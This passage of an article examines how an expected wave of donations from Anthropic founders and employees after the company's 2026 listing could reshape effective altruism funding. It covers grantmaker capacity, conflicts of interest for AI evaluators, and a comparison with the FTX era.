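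Other members were delighted. Matt Reardon, who has worked as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2026 that the mood reminded him of 2022, when someone with a plausible idea could get funding, move to California and get started. He regretted that he had been slow to see this at the time and had let the people he advised make excuses. He predicted that effective altruists would again launch ambitious projects and be proud of the name.

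Reardon does not want to recruit with money, though. He thinks the movement will miss the people it needs if it offers only comfortable, narrowly defined research jobs. He argues that the people it needs start by asking what kind of person they want to be, rather than "how do I get a good job out of this?" Few grantmakers would disagree, but applicants who want a good job can easily learn to talk about character.

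### Getting ready to spend it

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, argued in December 2025 that ordinary donors should give sooner, because a charity that will receive a great deal of money next year needs donations more now than it will then. Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving said in February that organisations should expect more press attention and start investing in "high-integrity conduct" before it came.

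For AI safety, the harder problem is finding people who can judge proposals. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving had three grant investigators for technical AI safety, who handled more than $140 million in grants that year, or about $47 million each. If a tenth of the founders' pledges went to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $1.1 billion a year, which would require 24 investigators working at the same pace. The whole field has between 30 and 60 grantmakers of every kind. Coefficient Giving's staff thought the quality of their grants had stayed about the same as the total rose from $40 million in 2024. That is encouraging, but they were assessing their own grants, and the next increase could be much larger.

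Some people have already been hurt by relying on a forecast of funding. One member of the EA Forum recalled that when FTX's money appeared, people left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations. A few months later the money was gone, and more people than before were competing for what remained. The member guessed that hundreds might have done this, and advised others against basing a hard-to-reverse career decision on the prospect of Anthropic money.

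Charities outside AI have been preparing too. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) describes preparations at GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone. Recipients without a phone can buy one from the charity for about $15, so it has raised investment to supply many more phones. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new support for work on animals. He also told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to depend too much on any one funder.

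Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expected much more money for this kind of work. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it might grow a lot but that he didn't expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant. It now runs funds for separate causes, including global health, animal welfare and AI safety, and invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. That could suit an Anthropic engineer who has no time to study charities. It would also mean the same few people as before made many of the new donors' decisions.

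### Donors who own part of an AI company

The most serious worry in 2026 was about the donors, because many organisations that might receive Anthropic's money also study, test or criticise AI companies. In February, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of its models. The policy recommends that leading companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires them to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, noted on LessWrong that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits most likely to do the reviewing.

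Those nonprofits have different rules on donations. METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it had also turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. In March the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees.

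Groups that want to stop or pause AI development expect to get very little. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Nobody can check that motive, and a simpler explanation would also account for the lack of funding. People who think Anthropic should shut down rarely take jobs there, so its employees will mostly believe that a careful company can make AI safer by building it. They will give to organisations that share this view.

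The matching scheme has the same effect. If a longer-serving employee gives $1 million in shares to a research charity, Anthropic adds $3 million. The match covers charities but not organisations set up to lobby, so the same employee should prefer a lobbying group only if it looks four times as good per dollar. Anthropic does fund some political work itself. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

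The founders also have a conflict of interest, even though they have pledged to give money away. If campaigners won a law that slowed AI development and Anthropic's share price fell by a tenth, the founders' pledges would shrink by about $11 billion. A founder who cared only about doing good would still have to weigh that loss, and so would every charity that was counting on the money. The founders would also keep their influence after giving away most of their shares. Together they control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and Sataua calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their stake and keep a say in how those votes are cast. A separate trust can appoint most of the board.

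Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford and a severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that employees' gifts could not replace rules for the whole industry, because any company would struggle to resist competitive pressure. But he said he would be "very enthusiastic" if the employees used their money to improve their own industry, which they know better than malaria.

The new donors might make AI safety less dependent on a single point of view. More than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, through what is now Coefficient Giving, according to an estimate from early 2025. In October 2025 the grantmaker asked for other funders who would "correct our blind spots". Thousands of employees who chose their own charities would be a more varied group than the couple behind Good Ventures and their advisers, even if they all worked for the same company. If they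 let Coefficient Giving choose for them, the extra money will not correct those blind spots.

One member of the EA Forum suggested checking in five years whether the donors had captured the field. Possible signs would be that money from Anthropic shares supplied more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, that organisations calling for binding limits on AI had grown more slowly than the rest, and that METR had grown more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic. These figures would be useful, although campaigners can also lose funding because their campaigns fail.

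### The claim that Anthropic is the movement's centre

In May 2026, in the comments on *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, Richard Ngo called Anthropic "implicitly the cultural/financial/leadership center of EA". He cited Oliver Habryka's claim that most of the movement's talent worked there. Ngo hadn't tried to check the claim, but it seemed roughly right to him.

Habryka had actually made a narrower claim, that Anthropic employed more than half of the people in effective altruism who work on AI safety, weighted by talent. When someone asked how he knew, he said he had kept spreadsheets over several years and discussed the figure with other people, and that his best guess was about 55%. The other participant remained sceptical, particularly if the count included people who don't do technical work. The number depends on who counts as an effective altruist, which jobs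 count as safety work and how talented Habryka thinks each person is, so someone else could get quite a different answer from the same list of names.

A commenter, Denkenberger, pointed out the difference, and Ngo corrected his comment. Denkenberger also denied that Anthropic was the movement's cultural centre or leader. Anthropic's vacancies were a tiny share of the jobs 80,000 Hours recommended, and he didn't think its staff wrote much of what was popular on the EA Forum. He accepted that it might become the movement's financial centre, and said that many effective altruists were "desperately hoping" for the listing so they could pay for work on malaria, animals and pandemics as well as AI.

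Michael Dickens agreed that Anthropic was not yet the movement's cultural centre, but thought it could become so if it supplied most of the money. He thought that would plausibly be quite bad, because he finds typical views about AI at Anthropic far too reckless. His prediction is reasonable, since funders pay for the jobs, fellowships and conferences through which newcomers learn what the movement believes.

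### Hopes and doubts outside the movement

Peter Singer, whose writing on poverty influenced many of these donors, told Pollard that the money was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to act on extreme poverty. But donors could not spend all $112 billion on bednets at $4,000 per life saved, because the cheapest opportunities would run out long before the money did.

Some historians and critics of philanthropy are less sure that the money will come. Benjamin Soskis of the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, said that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expected the sense of danger around AI to make these donors give with more urgency. Émile Torres, a philosopher and long-standing critic of effective altruism, warned in Transformer that people's values drift, and said that those of leading figures in the movement already had.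 David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, thought the founders would give slowly at first because they were busy. He expected them to keep their promises eventually, because he couldn't see what else they would do with so much money. Wenar also expected most of the donors to honour their pledges.

Kat Rosqueta, who runs a centre for philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, was more concerned about what the donors know, because someone who has worked very hard in one part of the technology industry has had little time to learn about other people's problems. One reader of Transformer thought it was right to ask whether AI safety groups should take money from the companies they study, but couldn't see why anyone would worry about billions of dollars going to carefully vetted charities that save lives.

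### How this differs from FTX

| | FTX, 2021–22 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wealth | A cryptocurrency exchange that secretly passed customers' money to its founder's trading firm | Shares in an AI company with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Donors | Mainly one man | Seven founders with nearly equal stakes, and perhaps 2,600 employees |
| Attitude to the label | Openly effective altruist | Leaders keep their distance |
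| Screening | One fund, with over 100 outside regrantors | Whatever each donor or adviser chooses |
| If the price falls | Grants stopped, and some recipients had to return money | Later gifts shrink, but charities keep what donors have already given |

The clearest difference from FTX is the source of the wealth. FTX's bankruptcy led to demands that grantees return their grants. Kaufman told Transformer that nobody could make the same demand over donated shares that employees had honestly earned, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. A listed company must also publish audited accounts, which FTX never did. Still, Reardon compares members' worry about an AI bubble in 2026 with their worry about a cryptocurrency bubble in 2022, when the real danger was fraud and nobody suspected it.

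If one founder loses interest or does something disgraceful, six remain, each with about $16 billion pledged at the offer price. In 2022, by contrast, the movement's second great fortune depended on the honesty of one person. But the seven founders and all the employees own shares in the same company, so a fall in the share price would shrink all their fortunes at once.

FTX's founder was proud to be an effective altruist, while Anthropic, in Reardon's words, "hems and haws". *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* complained that the company's president has called the movement's name outdated. But the personal ties are still close. According to Transformer, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence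 laboratory combined.

This reticence may change who the movement attracts. A student in 2022 could get free travel by professing an interest in effective altruism. Someone who wants Anthropic's money in 2027 will probably do better to look like an AI safety researcher, and won't need to mention effective altruism. If so, the people who come for the rewards will mostly end up in AI safety, where results are hard to judge, and local effective altruism groups will see fewer of them than during the last boom.

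Screening could well be weaker than it was at the Future Fund, whose staff at least checked the grants its regrantors proposed. An Anthropic employee with a donor-advised fund can give to any eligible charity after one persuasive conversation. As with the regrantors, an applicant with a false story can keep trying until somebody believes it, and there may be thousands of donors, compared with about a hundred regrantors. Professional advisers would catch some of these cases, which is one argument for letting Coefficient Giving and its rivals handle the money, even though the grants would be less varied.

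A fall in the share price would do the most damage after charities had begun to expand. Most donors can't protect themselves by selling early, because their sales are restricted, and nobody is obliged to make up a charity's loss. Coefficient Giving may not be able to fill the gap either. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025, so some of the money they have set aside for giving would also lose value. If the price fell because AI had stopped improving, the danger that AI safety groups work on would at least be less urgent. But a malaria charity that had hired staff in expectation of donations from the same shares would have just as many children to protect and less money.
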